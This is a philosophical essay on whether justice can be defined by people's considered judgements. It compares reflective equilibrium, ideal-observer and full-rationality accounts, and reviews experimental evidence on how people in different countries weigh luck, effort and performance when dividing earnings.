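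Daniels replied that in a wide equilibrium no judgement is beyond revision. Even the judgement that it is wrong to inflict pain gratuitously could be revised, though we might have to imagine people very unlike the ones we know. So the process can do more than rearrange prejudices. He also suggested that people may agree more than we think about background matters, such as what persons are like and what morality is for, and that this agreement might make moral disputes easier to settle.

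Weissbord objects that the background theories rest on considered judgements too, and that Daniels would let us drop a theory if it led to principles we couldn't accept. We would then be testing our beliefs only against our other beliefs. Daniels admitted that if people disagree about the judgements behind their background theories, it isn't clear how much easier their disputes become to settle. If Ana and Ben trace their quarrel about pay to one about free will, they understand each other better but still can't tell X and Y who is owed what.

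T. M. Scanlon's reply is better because it gives up the assumption that made the charge seem damaging. According to Scanlon, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, we can accept that someone is well informed and has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without accepting that she is justified in holding the principles she reaches, let alone that the principles are justified. When Ana discovers that Ben's equilibrium differs from hers, she should find out where their reasoning diverged. They may have started from different judgements or revised them differently, or one may have considered a principle that the other missed. At each point of difference she can ask who made the better decision, and she may change her mind. If she can fault neither, she may conclude that both views are equally justified. Scanlon calls that conclusion pluralism, and it is no less objective than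 the conclusion that one view is better justified.

This works well if considered judgements are evidence, since two people can be equally justified even though one is wrong. A response-dependent theorist can't say this, because if a division is just *because* someone would judge it just in reflective equilibrium, a person who has reached equilibrium can't be wrong about it. If S is the individual, Singer's description of rival theories that are each valid for the people who hold them is accurate. His description is more doubtful as a reading of Rawls, who tried to leave such questions aside and in 1974 called the method "a kind of psychology".

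### Asking the public

A philosopher who suspects that her judgements are peculiar to her can find out what other people think. David Miller, whom Knight quotes in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, doubts that we can even tell whether a judgement is considered by examining it on our own. He thinks we need to see whether the people around us share it and, if they don't, why not.

Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, compares four versions of the method by who supplies the material and who does the work.

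| Version | Source of principles | Source of judgements about cases | Who reconciles them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniels, Michael DePaul, Scanlon | Philosopher | Philosopher | Philosopher |
| Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit | Philosopher and public | Philosopher and public | Philosopher, perhaps with the public |
| Miller | Public | Philosopher | Philosopher |
| Early Rawls | Philosopher | Public | Philosopher |

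For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and professionals who work with them, and said they revised their theory in light of the interviewees' theories as well as their intuitions. Baderin thinks this expects too much of interviewees. Most people don't hold views as structured as philosophical principles, and their general views may conflict with their views about cases. She cites a study in which people denied that lucky talents deserve extra reward, but tended to say that particular talented individuals did deserve it. She also found that Wolff and de-Shalit mostly fitted what people told them into categories they had already chosen, though they added one, being able to communicate in the local language.

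Her own proposal is to take only judgements about cases from the public and leave the rest to the philosopher. We can't use a judgement to support a principle if we derived the judgement from that principle, and philosophers know which answers suit which principles. Some also have a professional stake in a particular principle. If Cal has spent ten years defending luck egalitarianism, his view about the two workers is weak support for it, and the views of people who have never heard of luck egalitarianism are better evidence. Baderin borrows a comparison with scientific experiments, where researchers get independent coders to classify the observations so that knowledge of the experiment's aim can't affect the coding. Researchers can also look for signs that the public's judgements aren't considered ones. For example, if people's answers vary with their social class, self-interest may be influencing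 them.

The public will often disagree too. Baderin would start from the majority's judgement and give it less weight the more people dissent. If 60 per cent of those asked sided with Cal, the philosopher would start from Cal's division but could still abandon it for a principle she found convincing. That seems more sensible than the 1951 rule, under which she would have to discard all the answers.

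But Baderin assumes that reflective equilibrium aims at moral truths that don't depend on anyone's judgement, so her argument doesn't support a theorist who wants the majority's judgement to *make* Cal's division just. People who know no philosophy may be better at identifying what is just, but that is no obvious reason to let their judgements constitute the standard.

### A community's shared meanings

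Michael Walzer gave a society's common understandings more authority than that. In a line that Knight quotes, he wrote that "in matters of morality, argument simply is the appeal to common meaning". On this view, the right way to divide the value of 100 units depends on what pay means where X and Y live. Ben is right in a town where people understand wages as a return for what one produces, and Ana is right in a commune whose members regard the takings as common property. This explains how justice can vary from place to place, and it spares people from outsiders telling them what their own institutions are for.

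Knight objects that shared meanings very likely depend on factual error, bad inference, self-interest, historical accident and brute strength, so a theory that defers to them cannot criticise them. In a society where people understand a married woman's wages as her husband's property, and where most wives, having grown up with the idea, agree, an appeal to shared meanings would support the husbands' claim to those wages.

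A defender of Walzer could answer that the society probably has other shared ideas, perhaps that workers should keep what they earn, and that a critic can use these against the practice. Reformers often do argue like this. But then the wives' claim to their wages depends on whether their neighbours happen to hold inconsistent ideas, which seems strange. The appeal to common meaning also doesn't help where there is no common meaning. If Ana, Ben and Cal are neighbours and the rest of the town is as divided as they are, Walzer's test selects none of their answers.

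Knight wants people to study the views of others, including those in other societies, because the comparison may show how their own institutions have shaped them. He also wants them to seek experiences that offset their upbringing, as a white middle-class man might by watching a film about the lives of black working-class women. The individual still makes the final decision, so in the basic formula other people influence the respondent's judgement but are not themselves respondents.

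### If people had been different

Whichever actual people make up S, they could have judged differently. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, thinks that on a response-dependent view there are probably possible worlds in which kicking dogs is morally required. The equivalent for justice would be a world in which human beings enjoy the suffering of the weak and all judge, after calm and well-informed reflection, that inflicting it is just. The basic formula seems to imply that cruelty would be just in such a world.

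The usual reply, also given to Blackburn's example of maltreating animals, is to fix the standard to the responses people actually have. David Wiggins and David Lewis both stated versions of it. It works like defining a metre by the length of a particular rod. If the rod had been longer, it would have been more than a metre long, because "metre" refers to the rod's actual length. Likewise, cruelty in the imagined world is unjust because *we* would judge it unjust, whatever the people there think.

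Lewis, whom Koons quotes, suspected that this only makes the worry harder to state. The cruel people could likewise fix the meaning of "just" by their own actual responses. Our sparing the weak might then be unjust by their standard, and we could defend ours over theirs only by saying that it is ours.

It is also unclear who "we" are. Koons points out that even actual people, given full information and a vivid imagination, would respond in ways that reflect their existing moral commitments. Someone committed to animal rights would probably condemn the painless killing of animals for food, and someone else might not. He uses the phrase "myth of the innocent disposition" for the belief that everyone has the same underlying dispositions, untouched by upbringing, which ideal conditions would bring out. The theorist can't require the respondents to have the *right* commitments without arguing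 in a circle. Choosing people with no moral commitments wouldn't help either, because their responses would be too crude to settle much.

Koons directs his argument at accounts based on feelings and desires. He is less worried about accounts based on judgement, since we can more easily criticise a judgement as irrational than a feeling or desire. That is an advantage when one side has reasoned badly, but Ana and Ben may both have reasoned without mistakes. Their upbringings could have shaped their judgements about desert as much as they shaped their feelings.

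The word "we" is also vague about time. If it covers everyone who has ever lived, it includes many people who approved of slavery, some of them after much thought. If it covers only people alive now, a slave owner in 1750 could likewise have tied justice to the responses of his contemporaries, and the resulting standard might have permitted slavery.

### Does the choice of respondents assume a view of justice?

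In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls tried to choose his judges neutrally. He criticised ideologies that claim knowledge of justice for one race or social class, and he picked traits that people everywhere can have and that help a person to find things out. Intelligence and knowledge of the facts fit that description well enough, but sympathy fits less well. A nobleman might be clever, well informed and open to argument, yet sincerely believe that the interests of serfs matter less than his own. He isn't competent by Rawls's standard, because he won't weigh their interests as if they were his. Most people today would disqualify him too, but probably because they think that serfs are owed equal consideration, which is already a view about justice.

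A response-dependent theorist also can't borrow Rawls's reason for choosing these traits, which is that people who have them are more likely to find the right answer. If the judges' responses make an answer right, there is no right answer beforehand for them to find. The theorist needs some other reason to prefer certain people's judgements, and the reasons that come to mind are moral, for instance that people who have to live under a law should have a say in it.

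The same difficulty arises across borders. Suppose a country subsidises its farmers and thereby ruins farmers abroad. If S is the country's citizens, the foreign farmers' judgements don't affect whether the subsidy is just. The citizens might still consider the foreign farmers' interests, as they do those of infants, who can't make considered judgements. But the foreign farmers can make such judgements, and disagreements about justice between countries include whether a country must take those judgements into account. A theorist who defines S by citizenship therefore takes a side on that question.

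If the formula were used to choose its own respondents, the right S would be whichever group people would judge it just to use. But that leaves open which people are to judge this, and any answer raises the same question again. Koons reports a similar argument by Lillehammer about the conditions C. On this argument, either it is a response-independent fact that some conditions are better than others, or the explanation runs into a regress or a circle.

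A theorist can avoid the regress by accepting a few moral claims, such as that everyone deserves equal consideration, without explaining them by anybody's responses. The formula would then cover only the rest of justice. This is a considerable concession, but the formula would still cover wages and taxes, where people are least sure of the answer. Equal consideration also seems to favour a large S, perhaps everyone who can make a considered judgement. Ana, Ben and Cal would all belong to it, so a single answer about X and Y would have to come from stricter conditions on their judgements or from a rule for combining them.

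## Under what conditions a judgement counts

Ana, Ben and Cal might still agree if their judgements counted only under stricter conditions. Under the loosest C, every judgement people actually make counts. Hardly any theorist accepts that. Suppose an employer approves of a pay scale because she has misread it and thinks the night shift earns more than the day shift. If her actual judgement settles whether the scale is just, it stops being just once somebody corrects her.

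The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) gives a more general reason, against the view that an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. On that view, everyone is infallible and has nothing left to learn about right and wrong, so moral progress is impossible and reflection is a waste of time.

Idealisation replaces people's actual responses with those they would have if they were better informed, calmer, more impartial or more reflective. This allows people to be mistaken, because what someone thinks now may differ from what she would think under those conditions. A condition can correct people's mistakes without bringing them into agreement, or the reverse, though theorists often hope that the same conditions will do both.

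### Firth's ideal observer

The American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the best-known specification in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). On his theory, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. He gave this observer six traits.

| Trait | What it involves | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience about non-moral facts | Knowing every fact except the moral ones | Excluding factual mistakes |
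| Omnipercipience | Imagining all those facts at once, as vividly as if perceiving them | Stopping the observer from neglecting suffering that is far away or known only as a statistic |
| Disinterestedness | Having no special interest in any particular person or group | Excluding self-interest and favouritism |
| Dispassionateness | Having no emotions, such as jealousy or personal hatred, towards particular people | Excluding grudges and infatuations |
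| Consistency | Reacting in the same way to the same act every time | Excluding whims |
| Normality | Being an ordinary human being in all other respects | Giving the observer human reactions |

Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, even facts about geology that nobody needs to settle a pay dispute. If Firth had required only the relevant facts, he would have had to say which facts are relevant, and that is partly a moral question. Ana, for example, thinks the workers' output is irrelevant to what they are due. Firth left out moral facts because including them would have made the theory circular.

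Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal become ideal observers. They already have nothing at stake and no feelings about X or Y in particular. Each can apply a rule consistently to every pair of workers in the country. Vividly imagining X's tired arms and Y's frustration with a slow machine might make them sorrier for both workers, but it wouldn't help them decide how to divide the money.

Omniscience could make more difference. Suppose they learn that people's capacity for effort comes almost entirely from their genes and early childhood. Cal, who thinks luck shouldn't affect pay, may decide that X's effort was luck too and move to 50/50. Or he may decide that effort is a person's own whatever caused it, and stay at 60/40. Ben can keep his judgement, because he bases pay on output, which hasn't changed. The discovery affects someone's judgement only in combination with a view about what deserves reward,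 and the three disagree about what deserves reward.

Because Firth's formula refers to *any* ideal observer, a single dissenter is enough to make a claim about rightness false. Requiring the observer to be normal might exclude Ana, if most people think effort deserves some reward. But if "normal" means statistically typical, then majority opinion decides whether effort deserves reward. If it means having a healthy sense of justice, the condition has the same fault as Wright's requirement that the judge be morally suitable.

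### Lewis and imaginative acquaintance

David Lewis set less demanding conditions. In his paper for the 1989 symposium with Smith and colleagues, he proposed that values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it, so an addict who wishes he had no craving for a drug doesn't value the drug. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, meaning a vivid and accurate idea of what it would be like to have it.

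Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that this requires the ability to imagine accurately, but not knowledge of every truth. Someone can know what it is like to live on Y's wages without knowing the boiling point of lead. Lewis thought that even this was hard to achieve, and that in practice we have to settle for imagining as well as we can.

His condition probably would remove some disagreements about justice. A factory owner who has never worried about rent may approve of a low wage until he imagines living on it for a month. But we can learn by imagining an arrangement what it would be like for the people under it, whereas Ben thinks justice also depends on what they did beforehand. He and Ana can both imagine perfectly how X would resent an equal split and how relieved Y would be, but they would still disagree about whether X's resentment was justified.

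Lewis could accept this result. He took "we" to mean the speaker and people with similar dispositions, and left open how many people that is. If Ana and Ben turned out to have different dispositions, they would have different values. But this result would be a problem for an account of justice that is meant to settle what the employer owes X and Y.

### Smith and full rationality

Michael Smith thought agreement was necessary because without it no judgement of rightness would be strictly true. His condition for a judgement to count is full rationality, which Smith (2009) describes as a state that reason gives no grounds to criticise. Lillehammer (1999) summarises the view in *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* as saying that a fully rational person has full information and has reached reflective equilibrium.

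Smith explained the second part in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that good deliberation includes looking for a more unified set of desires. For example, someone who wants to help her sister, her neighbour and her old teacher may acquire a general desire to help people because she finds that it makes better sense of all three. She may then lose a desire that doesn't fit, such as the hope that a colleague will fail. If reasoning can create and remove basic desires in this way, people who start with different desires could end up with the same ones.

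Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, picks out two claims in the book. The first is that statements about what people have reason to do are true only if all fully rational creatures would converge in their desires. The second is that we can be fairly confident they would.

Smith argued that convergence is necessary because people who debate right and wrong, unlike people with different tastes in painting, assume that somebody is mistaken. He added that it would be arbitrary for people's reasons to depend on whatever they happened to want at the start.

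Smith's confidence that rational people would converge came from history. Disputes over slavery, democracy, workers' rights and the status of women once seemed impossible to settle, but moral argument helped to settle them in many places. He thought that many disputes persist because one side or the other relies on tradition or authority instead of reflecting.

Sobel argues that Smith justifies neither claim. The way people argue shows at most that they assume there is one answer. The historical record is mixed evidence, because wars, strikes and elections also helped to end those disputes. Defenders of slavery often relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, whereas Ana, Ben and Cal have no false beliefs about X and Y to give up.

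Making each person's desires more unified needn't make the three agree either. Ana's desires might centre on the workers' standing as equals, Ben's on people's claim to what they produce and Cal's on protecting people from bad luck. Each could extend that concern to new cases and drop desires that conflict with it. All three would then be more coherent, but no closer to agreement. To show that Ana's concern would give way to Ben's, Smith would need a principle of reason that counts against hers, and coherence alone doesn't supply one.

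Smith did have a reply to people who hold out against everyone else. He imagined a successful criminal who believes he has reason to get rich whatever the harm to other people, although almost everybody disagrees. Smith thought the criminal was intellectually arrogant, and so not fully rational. This reply has some force against one dissenter, but very little against three evenly matched judges. The reply also seems to depend on other people's judgements being evidence about reasons. On Smith's own account, facts about reasons depend on what fully rational people would agree to want, so present opinion is evidence only if we already expect rational people to end up agreeing with it.

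Smith has since given up part of his account in *The Moral Problem*, where he tried to show how reason can criticise desires for things wanted for their own sake. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls that answer wrong and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) derives two moral principles from this approach. One resembles the principles of deontologists, who hold that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they produce good results. The other resembles consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. He says we need to weigh these principles against each other. Two people who accept both might weigh them differently, so it isn't obvious that the new theory would give X and Y a single answer.

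### The order of reflection

As Rawls allowed, even one person may not converge with herself. Suppose Ben has three thoughts to consider:

- **The draw.** X got the better machine by lot, and it seems wrong for a lottery to decide anyone's pay.
- **The childhood.** X works hard because of a stable upbringing, which X did nothing to earn.
- **The rain.** Two neighbours farm equal plots and rain falls on only one of them. It seems wrong to make the lucky farmer hand over half of the extra crop.

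Ben adopts a principle that fits the first case he thinks about. After that, he keeps the principle unless a new case seems overwhelming.

If he begins with the draw, he concludes that luck should never affect what people get. The childhood then looks like more luck, so he moves to 50/50. By the time he reaches the rain, his principle has already worked well in two cases, and he decides that his sympathy for the lucky farmer was a prejudice in favour of property and ends up agreeing with Ana.

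If Ben begins with the rain, he concludes that people may keep what luck brings them as long as nobody cheated. The draw was fair, so X may keep the proceeds of the better machine. The childhood doesn't change his mind, because nobody cheated there either, so he stays at 70/30. In both versions he considers the same three thoughts and ends with consistent views.

A rational person would arguably notice this and correct for it. Ben could do this by accepting only conclusions that he would reach in any order, but neither 50/50 nor 70/30 passes that test, so he would have no judgement about the two workers. Or he could consider everything at once, like Firth's observer. The order then wouldn't matter, but he would have to decide how much weight to give the rain relative to the draw, and he and Ana might weigh the two cases differently.

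In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example that is harder to blame on poor reasoning. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her thinks of it as brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had opened her eyes. Full information seems to require her idealised self to read the novel, but she could reasonably doubt that this self would speak for her afterwards.

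### Enoch's challenge

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked the more basic question of whether a response-dependent theorist has any good reason to set such conditions. According to Sobel, the main argument uses the example of a watch.

1. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a charged battery.
2. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on your watch, and a charged battery makes the watch more likely to show the correct time.
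3. If the reading on your watch *made* it that time, any reading would be correct, and you would have no such reason to check the battery.
4. Response-dependent accounts treat our responses like the watch in step 3, so their defenders can't justify conditions such as calm and full information in this way.

Enoch also considered the defence that idealisation gives more believable verdicts. He granted for the sake of argument that it does. But many different theories could be adjusted to give the same verdicts, so he thought a theory needed further support. Choosing conditions just to get the right results would be ad hoc.

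Defenders of idealisation could also appeal to ordinary practice, as Lewis had. When we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replied that we do this because we believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value and that imagination helps us find them. He conceded that his argument doesn't refute revisionary theorists, who admit that ordinary thinking assumes independent facts and propose response-dependence as a replacement for that thinking. This is a large concession, because several leading defenders of idealisation, including Lewis and Richard Brandt, had presented their theories in that spirit.

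Enoch also thought that the usual motives for response-dependence favour people's *actual* responses. Peter Railton, for example, held that what is good for me must suit me and not leave me alienated from it. According to Enoch, this applies to me as I am, not to a better-informed version of me, so theorists who idealise depart from the motive for their own view.

### Sobel's reply

Sobel defends idealisation in theories of well-being that explain what is good for a person by what that person wants. He considers a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they would make each other miserable. He says that she doesn't really want the marriage they would have, only the one she falsely imagines. Accurate information matters because it ensures that a desire is for the thing as it is.

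He compares this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester lets the taster clean her palate between samples and changes the order of the flavours, in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first one. The tester doesn't need to know the answer already or believe that one flavour is best independently of what the taster likes. The conditions help to reveal independent facts about what each flavour tastes like. On this view, Enoch was right that good conditions help us to detect something, but wrong to think that it must be a fact about value.

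Sobel also denies that theorists should start from actual desires. If you would love butter pecan ice cream but have never tried it, it suits you already. Visitors who ask locals which restaurants are good don't feel alienated from the desires they form as a result.

In his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch maintains his objection and describes the problem more broadly. Theorists who say that our responses constitute moral or other normative facts rarely count all our actual responses, and instead privilege some of them. He had already said in 2005 that a theorist who selects some *actual* desires, such as those for things wanted for their own sake, needs to justify the selection just as much as one who idealises.

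Sobel seems to have met that demand in the case of information and imagination, and his answer also applies to judgements. The employer who misread the pay scale wasn't really judging the scale in front of her. But the same reasoning doesn't obviously support Firth's requirement of disinterestedness. A shareholder can have an accurate picture of a pay cut and approve of it because it raises her dividend, so a theorist who wants to exclude her judgement needs some other reason. Sobel confines his argument to well-being and grants that the ice cream example gives little support to theories of other values.

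### Letting the respondents choose the conditions

A theorist might let each person's actual preferences about how to reflect set the conditions under which that person's judgements count. Carlsmith, who had been drawn to a view on which a person's idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for that person, doubts that this works. If Ana trusts judgements that people reach through sympathy, while Ben thinks sympathy clouds the mind, they would reflect under different conditions and have even less reason to agree. One person's preferences about reflection may also conflict with each other, or be mistaken.

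Using the method a person would choose after ideal reflection leads to the same regress as letting the formula choose its own respondents. A method could recommend itself, but Carlsmith points out that this test is too easy to pass, since successful brainwashing would leave its victim grateful for it. Adding further checks doesn't solve the problem, because if the standard is what ten copies of you would think after a thousand years, there is no obvious reason to choose those numbers over a hundred copies or a billion years.

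He also doubts that a person with full information would still be recognisably human. Holding every fact in mind might take a brain the size of a galaxy, and such a being might prefer patterns of light that it can't explain to us over a world of happy puppies. If an idealised Ana said that Y should get 85 units, for reasons the actual Ana couldn't follow, it would be hard to see why the actual Ana should defer to her, let alone why Ben should.

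Carlsmith concludes that people can't keep trying to approximate an ideal self forever and have to decide for themselves what to value. This is sensible advice about how to live, but it is less useful for justice, because Ana's decision about what kind of person to be gives her no authority over how much X and Y get.

### Thin and thick conditions

A condition on judgement is thin if people with opposed views of justice could all accept it, and thick if it favours some of those views over others. Several conditions affect the three judges as follows.

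| Condition | Who remains | View of justice it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows every non-moral fact | All three | None |
| Imagines both workers' situations vividly | All three | None |
| Treats like cases alike | All three | Only what is common to most views |
| Chooses as if equally likely to be X or Y | Ana, if the chooser dislikes risk | What people produced doesn't affect what they are due |
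| Gives people credit for effort but not for luck | Cal | Luck egalitarianism |
| Respects people's claim to what they produce | Ben | Reward should follow output |

The condition of being equally likely to be X or Y makes the judgement depend on attitudes to risk, though it seems to require only impartiality. The total is fixed at 100, so a person with an even chance of being either worker can expect 50 units on average under any of the three divisions. Anyone who dislikes risk will therefore choose the equal split. Ben will object that this turns a question about what X and Y have earned into one about insurance. Firth's disinterestedness condition doesn't have this effect, because it only excludes special interests in particular people.

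Theorists can build thick conditions into a theory without intending to. Lillehammer's 1999 paper distinguishes conditions of circumstance, such as not being tired or drugged, from conditions of content, which concern what a person wants or approves of. People use each to correct the other. An employee may wonder whether she would have screamed at her boss if she had been less tired, but she may also decide that tiredness makes her a bad judge because she always ends up screaming at people. In 1997 Lillehammer presented cases in which the two conflict to at most 50 people in two European countries, and found some evidence that they treated content as more fundamental. The sample was small and informal, but if a calm and fully informed respondent approved of slavery, most theorists would probably use their own view of justice to look for something wrong with the conditions.

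We can choose the conditions for colour judgements for practical reasons, without relying on any view about what is red. Lillehammer (2000), in *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, notes that we can define colours by the responses of ordinary perceivers instead of exceptionally sharp-eyed ones, because we want as many people as possible to be able to use colour words accurately. With reasons for action, and likewise with justice, part of the dispute is which purposes are worth serving. An employer might favour conditions that bring quick agreement and prevent strikes, but Ben could reply that peace at X's expense is unjust.

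A theorist must also explain why agreement reached under the chosen conditions has authority. It is not enough that the conditions produce agreement. A pill that made everyone think like Cal would do that, but nobody would take the result as evidence that X is due 60.

Some conditions avoid the problem. Accurate information and vivid imagination help people to judge the actual arrangement instead of an imaginary one, and judging by any principle requires consistency. A modest form of impartiality also avoids it, because someone who approves of a wage only when she receives it isn't using the concept of justice that Rawls thought people with rival views share. Ana, Ben and Cal can all accept even equal consideration for X and Y, which is a moral requirement, but none of these conditions removes their disagreement.

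Smith could still be right to hope that people who met all these conditions would converge. But a theorist who relies on that hope is making a prediction about people unlike any who have existed, and no argument so far shows why their different starting concerns would disappear.

Thin conditions still exclude many judgements. Ana, Ben and Cal would all reject giving Y 90 units because the employer misread the output figures, or giving X more because X is a man. But thin conditions don't settle which of the three divisions favoured by Ana, Ben and Cal is just, and a condition thick enough to settle it assumes part of what they are arguing about.

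## How much people disagree about justice, and whether reflection reduces it

No study can directly test Smith's prediction that fully rational and fully informed people would converge. But researchers can measure how much ordinary people disagree when they have the same facts and nothing to gain, and whether discussion or further thought reduces their disagreement.

Some disagreements about justice are compatible with a response-dependent account. Suppose Ben believes that X got the better machine by lot, while a colleague believes that X saved up and bought it. They may disagree about pay only because they disagree about the facts, and any sensible version of C requires people to have the facts right. Ana and Ben's disagreement is more serious, because they know the same things but accept different principles.

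People can also accept the same principle but disagree about a case, as Ben and Cal might over what counts as X's contribution. Sometimes another fact will settle such a dispute. At other times the two people will turn out to have agreed only on the principle's wording, and then their disagreement is as troublesome as Ana and Ben's.

### Dividing earnings in the laboratory

An experiment from 2007 comes close to the case of X and Y, because participants' income depended partly on choice and partly on luck, as X's output did. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each (about 50 dollars) to invest. Chance determined whether a student's investment doubled or quadrupled. The researchers then paired the students, told them what both had invested and produced, and asked each to propose a division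 of the joint income.

Suppose one student invests 200 kroner at the high rate and produces 800, while the other invests 100 at the low rate and produces 200. The three ideals the researchers considered divide the 1,000 kroner differently.

| Ideal | Rule | Division | Estimated share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal amounts | 500 / 500 | 43.5% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to investment | 667 / 333 | 38.1% |
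| Libertarian | Each keeps what he or she produced | 800 / 200 | 18.4% |

Ana is a strict egalitarian in this sense, Ben is a libertarian, and Cal is close to the liberal egalitarians. Cal shared the 20 lucky units equally, which gave X 60. The liberal egalitarian rule would instead divide all 100 units in the ratio 50 to 30, which is what the workers would have made on equal machines, and give X 62.5. So two people can agree that effort should count and luck shouldn't, and still disagree about how much each worker should get.

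The students were dividing their own money, and self-interest affected their offers. On average they offered the other person 27 per cent of the total, and 31 per cent of offers left the other person with nothing. Since 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the ideals required, the researchers couldn't infer a student's ideal from her offer alone. They estimated the share of students holding each ideal with a model in which a student's satisfaction rises with the amount she keeps and falls with the square of the difference between that amount and the amount she thinks fair. These estimates are therefore indirect evidence about considered judgements, which Rawls didn't expect from people who stand to gain from one answer.

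Later experiments removed the conflict of interest by asking outsiders to decide. For *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism* (2020), Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden recruited 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians as "spectators". Each spectator decided whether to redistribute any of the money between two real people who had done the same small tasks online, one of whom had 6 dollars and the other nothing. Some spectators learned that a lottery had decided who got the money, and others that the worker with the money had been more productive. For a third group, a lottery had also decided, but each dollar given to the loser took two from the winner.

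The source of the gap made a large difference. After a lottery, 53.5 per cent of the Americans and 78.4 per cent of the Norwegians split the money equally. When the winner had been more productive, only 15.3 per cent of the Americans and 35.6 per cent of the Norwegians did. The cost of moving money had no statistically significant effect in either country.

Each spectator made only one decision, so the researchers couldn't say of any individual that she was a meritocrat, someone who accepts inequality that comes from performance but not from luck. They worked out the shares by comparing groups:

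- **Egalitarians** are the proportion who split equally even when one worker had been more productive.
- **Libertarians** are the proportion who left everything with the winner of a lottery. (This isn't the 2007 meaning, which was about keeping what one produces.)
- **Meritocrats** are the difference between the proportion who favoured the winner when performance decided and the proportion who did so when luck decided.

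The same team, with Erik Sørensen, then ran a similar experiment through the Gallup World Poll in 2018. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 65,000 people in 60 countries took part, and that they disagreed mainly about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. A journal published the study in September 2026, and *The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026) gives the worldwide share of people who held each view.

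| | Egalitarian | Meritocratic | Libertarian | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.3% | 37.5% | 29.4% | 17.8% |
| Norway | 35.6% | 42.5% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| 60 countries | 27% | 37% | 37% | None |

The worldwide figures leave nobody unclassified and add up to 101 because of rounding, so small differences between the rows mean little.

The researchers also measured how much inequality spectators left between the two workers, on a scale from 0, where both get the same, to 1, where one gets everything. Worldwide, the average was 0.366 when luck had decided who earned the money and 0.678 when performance had. News reports quoted this as an 85 per cent increase, and Mercer (2026), in *Merit or luck?*, warns against reading that figure as the proportion of people who favour unequal pay. When half of any money transferred was lost, the average was 14 per cent higher than after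 a lottery with no such loss.

People generally agree that performance matters more than luck, but they disagree a lot about how much either should count. They also disagree within countries. According to Rutar, Canada had the largest share of meritocrats, at 70 per cent, and China had the largest share of libertarians, at 71 per cent. So even where one view was most dominant, about three people in ten didn't hold it. A theorist who makes a nation's citizens the respondents and requires all of them to agree would get no verdict about lottery winnings in Canada or China.

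### What the spectators' choices measure

The spectators had complete information about where the inequality came from and no stake in the result, so they met two of the usual conditions for a considered judgement. But they answered one question in a survey and had nobody to debate it with.

The participants also *chose* a division, and a choice can express something other than a judgement about justice. Someone might leave 6 dollars with a lottery winner because she thinks it isn't her place to interfere, without believing that the winner is due the money. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Tungodden says that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, since people in some cultures believe that nothing happens by luck and every event has a meaning. If so, part of the difference between Norway and China could come from how people understood the case.

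The three categories also hide disagreement. Spectators in the American and Norwegian experiment learned which worker was more productive, but not by how much, or whether the reason was effort or ability. Ben and Cal would probably both have favoured the more productive worker and split a lottery prize equally. The researchers would have counted both as meritocrats, although the two disagree about what X is due.

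The categories also make people look more divided than they are. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that most respondents took intermediate positions rather than strict egalitarian or libertarian ones. High stakes made no significant difference to the views they measured, which is some reassurance that people weren't just saying what sounded good. In an experiment with MBA students at an Ivy League university, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) found that a large share fitted none of the three types. Many were "weak" meritocrats, who redistribute more when inequality comes from luck than when it comes from performance, but tolerate inequality in both cases.

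If most people give some weight to equality, some to performance and some to leaving things alone, they can reach agreement by adjusting the weights, without abandoning any principle. This may be no easier than abandoning one, because an argument can show that a principle has absurd consequences, but it is hard to think of an argument that performance deserves exactly 60 per cent of the weight.

### How much of the disagreement is about facts

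Outside the laboratory, people aren't told why one person earns more than another. *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad 2026) summarises a September 2026 comment in which Cappelen and Tungodden argue that people who share the meritocratic ideal often disagree about redistribution because they have different beliefs about what causes inequality. One person attributes wealth to effort and talent, and another to family background and luck. Full information would settle much of that dispute, so a response-dependent theorist needn't worry about it.

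The 60-country study suggests that correcting people's beliefs about the causes of inequality would leave many of their differences of principle in place. Participants also said how far they agreed with statements such as that the rich have had more luck in life than the poor. In draft slides from 2020, Almås and colleagues reported that people's fairness preferences were uncorrelated with their beliefs about the causes of inequality, and that both were associated with attitudes to redistribution. If egalitarians were just people who thought that success is mostly luck, one would expect their preferences and beliefs to be correlated. But the lack of a correlation doesn't show what happens when somebody actually corrects those beliefs.

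People can make the same judgment about justice because of a moral principle or because they are uncertain about the facts. Andre (2021) asked Americans how much money workers deserved for their effort when some of the workers faced circumstances that discouraged them from working hard. Participants rewarded effort in the same way whatever the circumstances. Some did so on principle. Others accepted that circumstances shape people's choices, but made no correction because they couldn't know what each worker would have done in equal circumstances.

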